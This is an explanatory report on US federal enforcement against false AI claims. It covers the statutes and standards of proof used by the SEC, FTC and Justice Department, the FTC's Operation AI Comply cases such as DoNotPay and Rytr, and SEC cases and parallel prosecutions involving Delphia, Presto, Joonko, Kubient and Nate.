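# How the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department act against false claims about AI

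## Which agency can act on a false AI claim, and what it must prove

Three US federal agencies act against people who lie about artificial intelligence (AI) or use it to defraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of shares and other investments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what businesses tell their customers. The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes crimes. The SEC and the FTC bring civil cases, which can end in court orders, payments and bans but never in prison. A civil agency and federal prosecutors sometimes bring separate cases, called parallel proceedings, over the same conduct.

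Who heard a false AI claim mostly determines which agency can act on it, and the case is harder or easier to win depending mostly on what the speaker knew.

### AI washing and AI-enabled fraud

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product or firm uses AI, or about what that AI does. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), traces the term to "greenwashing", the overstating of a product's environmental benefits. AI washing differs from AI-enabled fraud, in which someone uses working AI to commit fraud, for instance by cloning a relative's voice to ask for money, and the lie can be about anything.

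In 2024, Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, called for stiffer sentences for crimes that AI makes more dangerous. Those sentences would not obviously apply to a founder who only pretends to have AI.

Some schemes are close to the line between AI washing and AI-enabled fraud. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports an SEC suit against two shell entities over a crypto trading platform with supposed AI signals. According to the SEC, the operators impersonated advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities, recruited more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million. The signals never existed, so this is literally AI washing, though the AI claim served mainly to attract victims to an ordinary theft. If the operators had also cloned a real adviser's voice, the scheme would have been AI-enabled fraud as well.

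The SEC has a specialist unit that works on both fraud committed using AI and false claims about AI. The SEC (2025) created this Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit on February 20, 2025 to replace its Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit. The new unit has about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers, down from about 50 in the old one, according to *SEC Launches Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit Aimed at Safeguarding Investors* (Graham, Rubin and colleagues, 2025). Its seven priorities include fraud committed using AI, hacking, crypto and account takeovers, but do not mention AI washing by name. Three months later, SEC officials told a conference that AI washing was an immediate priority, according to DLA Piper's *SEC emphasizes focus on “AI washing” despite perceived enforcement slowdown* (2025). Madiha Zuberi, a lawyer in the unit, said that the staff look at whether a company has real machine learning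 or has labeled rule-based automation as AI. David Woodcock has run the whole enforcement division since May 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). He describes his approach as "back to basics", meaning offering, accounting and disclosure fraud.

### Old statutes, new claims

The SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department don't need a law specific to AI to act against false claims about it. They can use the FTC Act of 1914, the main securities statutes of 1933, 1934 and 1940, and the wire fraud statute of 1952. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, forbids fraud in the offer or sale of "any securities" and is not limited to claims about particular technologies.

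These laws have long applied to false claims about a company's technology. In the 1970s, two salesmen at a New York brokerage told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would have a new small car on the market within six weeks, but the company had no plans to build one. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds the same pattern in the SEC's later cases against Theranos, which ran most of its blood tests on other makers' machines, and Nikola, whose promotional video showed a truck that appeared to drive under its own power but was rolling downhill.

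This approach also means the SEC doesn't have to define AI. In March 2024 it settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed in filings, in a press release and on its website to use clients' data in AI that picked investments. As Latham & Watkins point out in *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing*, the SEC never ruled on whether the technology would have counted as AI if the firms had built it. It was enough that Delphia had not developed what it described and that Global Predictions could not back up its claims. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

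### What each agency must prove

The SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department must all show materiality, meaning that the false statement would matter to a reasonable investor's or consumer's decision. Some provisions also require scienter, the intent to deceive, while others require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

| Body and provision | Conduct | State of mind | Standard of proof |
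|---|---|---|---|
| SEC: Securities Act section 17(a)(1) | Scheme to defraud in the offer or sale of securities | Scienter | More likely than not |
| SEC: Securities Act section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Getting money through a false or misleading statement; a practice that deceives the buyer | Negligence | More likely than not |
| SEC: Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Deception in connection with buying or selling securities | Scienter | More likely than not |
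| SEC: Advisers Act section 206(1) | An investment adviser's scheme to defraud clients or prospective clients | Scienter | More likely than not |
| SEC: Advisers Act section 206(2) | An adviser's practice that deceives clients or prospective clients | Negligence | More likely than not |
| FTC: FTC Act section 5 | Deceptive acts or practices in commerce | None | More likely than not |
| DOJ: securities fraud | Willful breach of section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5; up to 20 years in prison | Willful deceit | Beyond reasonable doubt |
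| DOJ: wire fraud | Scheme to get money or property by lies sent over wires, including the internet; up to 20 years in prison | Intent to defraud | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The split within section 17(a) comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980). A lawyer for a company called Lawn-A-Mat had twice telephoned a supervisor to warn him that his salesmen were making false statements. The supervisor passed one complaint on and did nothing else, and the SEC sued him. The Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b), because words such as "manipulative" and "contrivance" describe deliberate conduct, and under section 17(a)(1), because "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" does too. The SEC does not have to prove scienter under section 17(a)(2), which covers untrue statements and contains no such language, or under section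 17(a)(3), which the Court read as concerned with the effect on investors.

The Court left open whether recklessness can count as scienter. Most lower courts have since decided that it can, which is why the SEC often alleges that a defendant "knew or recklessly disregarded" the truth, as it did in its case against the founder of the shopping app Nate (SEC, 2025).

Investment advisers face stricter rules because they owe their clients a duty of full disclosure. In *The Robare Group, Ltd., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding of negligence under section 206(2) against a Houston firm that had failed to tell clients about payments from Fidelity. The SEC did not have to show that any client had lost money. But the court threw out a second charge that the firm had *willfully* left the payments out of its SEC filings, because careless conduct cannot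 be willful. An adviser that carelessly overstates its AI is exposed under section 206(2) for what it told clients, but much less exposed under the separate rule on filings.

Of these provisions, Section 5 of the FTC Act is the one whose violation is easiest to prove. Under the FTC's policy since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The advertiser's intent is irrelevant. Advertisers must also have evidence for an objective claim before they make it, a requirement called substantiation, so a company that makes such a claim without evidence breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

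The FTC has limited power to obtain refunds and fines. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from going straight to court for refunds under its general power to seek injunctions. The FTC can still get refunds when a company has broken one of its specific rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can generally seek fines only for a breach of a rule or an earlier order.

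Prosecutors have the heaviest burden of proof and usually charge securities fraud and wire fraud together. Manhattan prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, the head of an AI startup, with both, along with identity theft (Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The founders of Nate and of Joonko, a hiring startup, also face both fraud charges.

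### Investors who lose nothing

A founder who lied to raise money may argue that nobody was hurt because the company grew and the investors' shares are worth more than they paid. Until 2025, some federal courts accepted a version of this defence to wire fraud, including the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers Manhattan.

In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through material lies, but does not require the victim to end up poorer. A contractor had won painting work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed invoices along. The contractor argued that the state had received full value because the painting was satisfactory, but the Court upheld the convictions.

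The ruling concerned public contracts, so applying it to investors requires a small inference. An investor who wires $5 million because of a lie about automation has parted with property, whatever the shares are worth later. A founder's sincere belief that everyone would make money is therefore a much weaker defence than it was before the ruling.

The argument now shifts to materiality, but the Court did not choose a test for it because the contractor had not disputed the point. The defendants favoured asking whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the statement. The government proposed a narrower test, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. The choice hardly matters if a founder claims full automation and has none, since investors value software companies largely because they can grow without hiring. It could matter if a founder claims 95% automation and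 has 85%, because a jury could easily find that the figure was important to investors but not the essence of what they bought.

The justices also disagreed about how far the ruling should reach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025). Justice Gorsuch worried that a babysitter who lied about her criminal record but looked after the children well would become a federal felon. He would have required proof that the victim did not get what she bargained for. Justice Sotomayor thought the Court should not have discussed cases in which the defendant delivers exactly what he promised. A founder might use that doubt to argue that there was no fraud because the investor did receive the shares. That argument is weak when the lie was about the company's main product, because a share in a business whose software does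 the work is different from a share in one whose employees do it by hand.

### One sentence, three audiences

Suppose a startup sells an app that reads and pays household bills. Its founder says, "Our app is fully automated," but forty clerks in a back office open the bills and type in the payments. The SEC alleges a similar arrangement at Nate.

If the claim appears in an advertisement, it reaches customers, so the case belongs to the FTC. The company is unlikely to succeed by arguing that customers whose bills were paid on time don't care whether a person or software paid them, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and people may well care that strangers are reading their medical bills. The FTC would ask for the records the company held when the advertisement ran, such as logs of how many payments the software made alone. It would not need to show that the founder knew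 the claim was false. The likely result is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stop, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which marketed itself as a robot lawyer, ended this way. Prosecutors could in theory charge wire fraud if the founder used the lie to win subscriptions, and after *Kousisis* it would be no defence that the bills were paid on time.

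If the claim appears **in a pitch to venture investors**, the SEC can act under section 17(a) and section 10(b), because shares in a private startup are securities. The outcome depends on the founder's state of mind. A founder who signs the clerks' pay cheques knows that the sentence is false, so the SEC can use every part of both provisions. It can ask a court for an injunction, civil penalties, disgorgement (surrender of the gains) and a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. DOJ can prosecute on the same facts if it can prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

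The SEC could still win under section 17(a)(2) against a founder who believed an engineer and never looked at the logs. It would have to show that a careful person would have checked and that the false statement brought in money. It could not get the ban, which requires a breach of section 17(a)(1) or section 10(b), and DOJ would have no case. If the engineer had forged the logs well enough to fool a careful founder, the SEC would have a case only against the engineer. The FTC could still act against the company over the advertisement.

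**In a public company's filing.** Suppose the startup has listed its shares and puts the sentence in its annual report. Section 17(a) applies only to sellers, so it covers the report only if the company is using it to sell securities. Section 10(b) applies when people who trade the shares among themselves are deceived. The SEC can also charge the company with filing an inaccurate report, which doesn't require proof of scienter.

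A filing also gives investigators more statements to compare. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, warns that misleading AI claims can appear in the business description, the risk factors and management's account of its results. A claim that an app "is fully automated" would be hard to reconcile with a rising wage bill elsewhere in the filing, or with a profit margin that management credits to AI without any basis. The SEC's staff may begin with a letter asking the company to explain what its AI does. The SEC can also bring charges. In January 2025 it settled charges against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company that was listed on the Nasdaq until September 2024. Presto's drive-through ordering system relied on human workers far more than the company had let investors believe.

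If the company is listed, prosecutors can also use a separate securities fraud statute, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It covers companies that file public reports and carries up to 25 years in prison.

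## Claims made to customers: the FTC's Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an "AI lawyer". Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. All five commissioners voted for every case except Rytr, which the three Democrats approved over the objections of the two Republicans.

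| Company | What it offered | Main legal theory | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A chatbot that does a lawyer's work | Claims false or lacking evidence | $193,000 | Consent order, January 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom | AI-powered shops earning five figures a month | False earnings claims; Business Opportunity Rule | $25 million judgment, partly suspended | Ban on selling business opportunities, August 2025 |
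| Ecommerce Empire Builders | AI-powered shops earning $10,000 a month | False earnings claims; Business Opportunity Rule | $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended | Ban on selling business opportunities, May 2025 |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from shops using AI software | False earnings claims; Business Opportunity Rule | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended | Ban on selling business opportunities, settled July 2025 |
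| Rytr | A tool that writes reviews | Giving others the means to deceive; unfairness | None | Consent order, December 2024; set aside December 2025 |

### How the FTC built the DoNotPay case

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a general membership. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company offered subscribers help with demand letters, parking tickets and small-claims lawsuits. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and told people they could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website credited a glowing quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a section of the paper's site for young people.

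According to the FTC, customers would take these advertisements to mean that DoNotPay's service operated like a human lawyer, in that it would apply the relevant law to their own facts and have enough knowledge to avoid complications such as missed filing deadlines. That is an objective claim, so DoNotPay needed evidence for it before running the advertisements.

DoNotPay had never hired a lawyer to check the documents, which would have been the obvious evidence, and its own employees had not tested the output of most of the legal features. The service combined a language model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nobody had trained any of these on a comprehensive and current body of American law.

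The FTC also said that an assault victim who chose "Sue Now" could enter only a short phrase about the incident. If the victim typed in further questions, the chatbot gave a stock reply about account settings. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

The FTC alleged that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it could rely on the lack of a test without proving that such letters were worse than a lawyer's. A second charge did require the claims to be false. DoNotPay had claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and had advertised documents, such as a residential lease, that were not available.

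DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required it to pay $193,000, equal to about 5,400 of the payments it charged every two months. The company also had to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to tell them about the case.

Under the order, DoNotPay may still sell legal help, and it may compare itself with a lawyer if it has "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The same condition applies if it claims to match an accountant, an architect or a doctor. DoNotPay must keep the evidence it relied on, along with any tests or complaints that cast doubt on the claim, for five years after it last uses an advertisement. The order lasts 20 years, and a breach can lead to fines.

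Without a settlement, the FTC would have had more trouble getting the $193,000. No specific FTC rule covered DoNotPay's advertising, so the agency would have had to use a longer process to get refunds, one that required it to show dishonesty. It had some evidence of dishonesty. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop calling its service the world's first robot lawyer, but the company kept doing so.

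### Why the shop cases rest on the Business Opportunity Rule

Ascend typically charged between $30,000 and $80,000 to open and run an online shop, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024). Clients usually needed at least another $15,000 in cash or credit for stock. Ascend told them to expect a five-figure monthly profit by the second year. Almost none earned it, and Amazon and Walmart suspended many of the shops for breaking their policies. After one client posted a negative review, his spouse received a text with a picture of a severed head and details about his child.

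Ascend had been selling shops since 2021 but only began to say that AI powered them in about 2023. None of the FTC's nine charges concerns the AI claim by itself. Two are about false promises of income and of a risk-free purchase, one is about threats, and one is about contracts that stopped customers from posting honest reviews. The other five are for breaches of the Business Opportunity Rule.

The FTC relied on that rule partly because of *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the 2021 Supreme Court decision that limited its power to get refunds. In its suit against Ascend, it sought to stop the scheme under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which now provides only injunctions. It sought money under section 19, which covers rule violations. The charge that Ascend's standard contract banned honest reviews also supports a claim for refunds, because Congress has told the FTC to treat such bans as rule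 violations.

The Business Opportunity Rule applies when a seller persuades someone to start a new business, takes a payment and promises to provide outlets, accounts or customers. An online shop counts as an outlet. At least seven days before the buyer signs or pays, the seller must give the buyer a document that covers any lawsuits against the seller, its refund policy and contact details for earlier buyers. If the seller mentions likely earnings, it must have written evidence and state how many buyers, and what percentage, earned that much.

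These breaches are much easier to prove than a false claim about software. To show whether Ascend gave buyers the document, the FTC did not need to examine Ascend's AI. But the rule only applies to companies that sell a way to make money, so it did not cover DoNotPay, which sold a service for people to use themselves.

The settlement covers the AI claim, although it was not a separate charge. The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) bars Ascend's owners from falsely claiming that a product will use AI to maximize revenue, and from selling business opportunities or business coaching again. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Stipulation for Court Order Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) approved the settlement on August 11, 2025.

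Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made shops for up to $35,000. Its owner, Peter Prusinowski, agreed to the same restriction on AI claims in the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. He can no longer sell business opportunities but, unlike Ascend's owners, he can still sell coaching. He also had to give up a rental property, four Rolex watches and the contents of several investment accounts.

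FBA Machine was previously called Passive Scaling. When customers asked for refunds and sued, its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, changed the name and began to advertise "AI-powered" tools for pricing products. The FTC put customers' losses at more than $15.9 million.

The defendants in these cases will pay less than the large judgments against them. Baranauckas (2025), in *E-Commerce Firms To Pay $15M To End FTC's AI Scam Claims*, reported that the FBA Machine firms would pay more than $15 million. But the FTC suspended part of that judgment because the defendants could not afford it, as it did with Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders. Customers will share whatever the seized accounts and property bring in. The defendants will owe the full sum only if they lied about their finances.

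### The dispute over Rytr

Rytr's AI worked, and the FTC did not accuse the company of lying about it, so the case is not about AI washing. It is closer to AI-enabled fraud, except that Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have committed the fraud.

Rytr offered more than 40 writing tools, including one for "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber could type in a few keywords or a product's name and get a detailed review. For $29 a month, they could generate as many as they liked. Some subscribers produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC said the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them.

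The Democratic majority relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks section 5 of the FTC Act if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.*, about a manufacturer that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, since the shops' customers did not know. The majority also charged Rytr with an unfair practice, arguing that its tool was likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

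Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that this stretched the theory too far, because customers can use Rytr to draft honest reviews, whereas a false wool label can only deceive. If a possible dishonest use were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be breaking the law too. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Betamax video recorders, which had many lawful uses even though people could also use them to copy broadcasts illegally. In his view, the seller of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. He also noted that the majority had not identified any published review generated with Rytr.

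Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, objected to the unfairness charge. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, she argued that the majority had shown no harm to consumers and had not weighed the tool's benefits, as the law requires.

The comparison with pencils is weak because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, invented details such as how well a face cream worked, even for honest users. But honest users could delete those details, and the lack of any published fake review was a serious gap in the case. The majority alleged that the tool had almost no legitimate use. Ferguson said he might have supported the complaint if that were true, but he found no facts in it to back up the allegation.

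The FTC made the Rytr order final in December 2024, again by three votes to two, and set it aside on December 22, 2025. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the only other commissioner was Mark Meador, also a Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast (2025).

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons: the complaint had not described a violation of section 5, and the ban on Rytr's review tool was an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders for such burdens. Setting aside the Rytr order was the FTC's first action on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* (2025). The commissioners considered the burden undue largely because Rytr had broken no law.

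The FTC still accepts the means and instrumentalities theory in three situations: when a company supplies deceptive marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, and when it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. A voice-cloning company could still be liable if it kept serving a customer after learning that he was impersonating a bank. But a company probably isn't liable just because its tool could help a fraudster, at least under the current commissioners.

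In the document that cleared Rytr, the FTC cited its case against DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement it would continue. Ferguson had supported that case from the start. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), issued the same day as his Rytr dissent, he said he was "happy to vote" for the complaint because it held AI companies to the same standard of honesty as any other business. He did not want the FTC to regulate AI as such.

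### The cases that followed

The FTC's cases in 2025 support this. In April it proposed an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing on general-purpose text, the detector was 53% accurate, barely better than chance. As with DoNotPay, the FTC objected that the company lacked evidence for a specific claim about its AI's abilities. The order requires Workado to have evidence for such claims in future.

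The FTC continued to pursue sellers of online shops. In March 2025, it sued Click Profit over a scheme that cost customers at least $14 million, according to PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*. The FTC alleged that Click Profit falsely claimed to use advanced AI and to have exclusive partnerships with brands such as Nike and Disney. The SEC says the founder of Nate made a similar false claim about AI to investors. Click Profit's operators agreed to leave the industry permanently and to stop making false claims about AI. The settlements include judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million against different groups of defendants, both partly suspended.

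In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses along with licenses to resell it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) brings claims under section 5, the Business Opportunity Rule and the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which covers sales by phone. The FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI had misrepresented how well its services performed, how much money buyers could make and its refund policy.

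The Telemarketing Sales Rule lets the FTC get around the limit in *AMG* even when the seller makes no promise about earnings. The rule forbids telemarketers from misrepresenting how well a product works, so a false claim about AI can violate it, and a court can order refunds for that violation. If DoNotPay had sold its robot lawyer by calling people at home, the FTC could have immediately asked a court to order refunds for the customers.

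## Claims made to investors: when prosecutors join an SEC case

Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto Automation each settled with the SEC over false or misleading claims about AI, without a parallel prosecution. The heads of Joonko, Kubient and Nate faced criminal charges as well as SEC suits. The main difference seems to be the evidence that someone lied deliberately. In two of the three prosecutions, the central lies were about revenue or customers.

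### Settlements with the SEC alone

Delphia advertised that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", according to Quinn Emanuel. The SEC faulted both firms for the claims and for lacking procedures to catch such misstatements. It censured them, fined them and ordered them to stop.

Presto's product did use AI. But according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025), Presto understated its reliance on human workers and did not tell investors that another company had for a time owned and operated the speech recognition in every installed unit. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that the SEC charged Presto under section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence, and under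 the rules on company reports. Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that Presto paid nothing.

### The cases with parallel prosecutions

| Company and defendant | What was false | Evidence of intent | Money raised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joonko: Ilit Raz, charged June 2024 | Allegedly, customers and revenue; the SEC adds claims about AI | Allegedly, forged bank statements and contracts, and a confession to a board member | At least $21 million (SEC); about $27 million (prosecutors) | No outcome announced |
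| Kubient: Paul Roberts, charged September 2024 | $1.3 million of revenue; test results for an AI tool | Invented test reports, sent to the auditor | About $33 million | Guilty plea; a year and a day in prison |
| Nate: Albert Saniger, charged April 2025 | Allegedly, that AI completed purchases | Allegedly, staff reports that the AI did not work, a hidden dashboard and staged demonstrations | More than $40 million | Not-guilty plea; both cases pending |

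Joonko said it used AI to match employers with job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC alleges that Raz, its founder, told an investor that revenue had reached $1.84 million in 2021, when it was no more than $100,000. She allegedly made up testimonials from companies that had never been customers, and forged bank statements when investors asked for records. When a board member confronted her in June 2023, she allegedly admitted the forgeries and said that Joonko had about 30 customers rather than more than 100.

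Only three of the 90 numbered paragraphs in the SEC's complaint set out false claims about Joonko's technology. Raz allegedly said that it used "seven different AI algorithms" and that matching was "automated from end to end". Prosecutors left these claims out. The charges in the Justice Department's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* are based on claims about customers and revenue. Rhinesmith, Marcus and Schaedler (2024) pointed out this difference soon afterwards in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. The prosecutors have not explained their choice, but a jury can understand a forged bank statement without hearing experts argue over what counts as AI. When the SEC (2024) announced its suit, Gurbir Grewal, then its enforcement director, called the alleged scheme "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

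Kubient sold KAI, a tool that was supposed to detect fake views of online ads. In late 2019 the company was short of money and wanted to list its shares. It agreed to scan two customers' data for $1.3 million and to buy data from them for about the same amount. The customers never sent anything to scan. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), Roberts told an employee to produce "sample" reports using figures he supplied, then had the finance chief send them to the auditor as proof of the work. Kubient told investors that in these tests KAI had stopped about 300% more fraud than the customers' existing suppliers.

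The fake sale made up about 95% of Kubient's revenue when it listed in August 2020. That December, one of KAI's developers opened the folders that supposedly held the customers' data and found data from other clients. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and a judge sentenced him in March 2025, according to *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Prosecutors described the case as accounting fraud. It was also partly about AI, because Kubient used the invented revenue as evidence that KAI worked. KAI did exist, though, and the case was resolved without anyone having to decide whether it was really AI.

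The Nate case is almost entirely about AI. Nate's app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site with one tap, and its founder, Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human help. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently.

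Two venture funds invested $4 million each in spring 2020, the SEC alleges, and a second round brought in about $34 million in 2021. Saniger sold $3 million of his shares that June. A year later the news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's AI, and the company could not raise more money. It closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had invested.

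The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on the liability of company directors and officers, called Nate "garden-variety fraud" that would have attracted prosecutors whatever the technology. That is right about the law, but the evidence is less ordinary because the government must prove what the software did and what Saniger knew about it.

### Why some cases bring prosecutors in

How false a company's claims about AI were does not explain who faces prosecution. Delphia paid $225,000 after describing something it had not built, while Roberts went to prison even though he had a real product. Investors' losses may matter more, since Joonko, Kubient and Nate all collapsed. But Presto was not prosecuted, although it also had public shareholders and had lost its Nasdaq listing by the time it settled.

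Prosecutors seem more likely to join an SEC case when there is evidence of deliberate deceit. Roberts supplied figures for tests that never happened, and Raz allegedly forged customers' signatures. By contrast, the SEC could charge Presto without showing that anyone there meant to mislead.

The treatment of Roberts's colleagues at Kubient fits this pattern. The SEC also sued Joshua Weiss, the finance chief, and Grainne Coen, who chaired the audit committee, according to its *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* (2024). Only Roberts appears to have faced criminal charges. Weiss had noticed that the amount of data in the reports did not match the invoices, and with Roberts's agreement he changed the reports before sending them to the auditor. But the SEC also says he relied on false information from Roberts when he told the auditor that the data had arrived. The SEC's *Joshua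 A. Weiss* (2026) records a $30,000 penalty and a three-year ban on serving as an officer or director.

Six cases cannot prove the pattern. Prosecutors rarely explain why they don't bring charges, and a settlement with a company may reveal little about what its executives knew. But the pattern fits a newer case from April 2026, in which prosecutors in Brooklyn charged officers of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation, and the alleged lies were about the company's finances.

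### How parallel proceedings run

The SEC and the Justice Department often file their cases on the same day, as they did over Joonko. In the Kubient case, the SEC sued Roberts after he had pleaded guilty. The two agencies share evidence while they investigate, and prosecutors thanked the SEC for its help with Kubient. Prosecutors will therefore probably read a founder's answers to the SEC's questions. They share less evidence with the SEC, because secrecy rules restrict what they can pass on from a grand jury.

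Once both cases are in court, someone often asks the civil judge to stay, or pause, all or part of the SEC's suit. Prosecutors have a strong reason to ask because the defendant could use the civil suit to learn much more about the government's evidence than criminal procedure allows. In a civil suit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial.

When deciding whether to stay an SEC case, judges weigh the defendant's right not to incriminate himself against the SEC's interest in moving ahead. They also consider the burden on the defendant, the court's time and the interests of third parties and the public. The court in *Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Blockvest LLC* set out these factors and quoted an earlier ruling that a stay is most justified when the defendant is already under indictment over the same matter, as Raz and Saniger both are.

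Courts do not automatically stay, or pause, an SEC suit even when the defendants also face criminal charges. In *Securities Exchange Commission v. River North Equity LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to pause a six-year-old SEC suit for two defendants with a parallel criminal case. Defendants who expect an indictment but do not yet have one are in a weaker position. In *Opinion and Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Stay Action*, three such defendants argued that the civil suit would expose their defence to prosecutors. The SEC replied that an indictment was only speculation, and the judge granted a 90-day stay.

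Without a stay, the defendant has to decide whether to testify in the civil case. If he does, prosecutors can use his sworn answers against him. If he refuses, the civil jury may hold his silence against him, which a criminal jury may not do. Defence lawyers therefore usually support a stay. *It May Help To Oppose Discovery Stay In Parallel Proceedings* (Krakoff, Miller and Marcus, 2019) argues that opposing one is sometimes better. Saniger, for example, might want to question Nate's engineers under oath before his criminal trial, since they allegedly told him that the AI did not work.

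A conviction usually settles most of the SEC's case, because the defendant cannot dispute again what the criminal court has decided. The court in the SEC's case then has to decide only how much the defendant must pay and whether to impose a ban. Bloomberg Law's *Kubient’s Stock Offerings Touted False Revenue From AI, SEC Says* (2024) reports that Roberts agreed to orders against further violations in a partial settlement filed with the SEC's suit. The SEC's *Saeid Jaberian* describes the same two steps in an unrelated fraud case. The court imposed injunctions and a ban in April 2025, and a later judgment ordered Jaberian to give up $66,749 plus interest.

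An acquittal would not end the SEC's case, since the SEC needs less proof and can rely on negligence for some of its charges. The SEC can also continue its case if prosecutors drop theirs. A New Jersey court shelved the SEC's suit against Gordon Coburn and Steven Schwartz, two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, during their prosecution. After the criminal case was dismissed, the SEC and both men asked the judge to reopen the suit and then pause it while they explored a settlement, according to the SEC's *S.E.C. v. Coburn, et al* (2025).

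### Where the Joonko and Nate cases stand

Raz is an Israeli citizen and was living in Israel when the SEC sued her. More than two years later, neither the SEC nor prosecutors appear to have announced a plea, a trial or a judgment.

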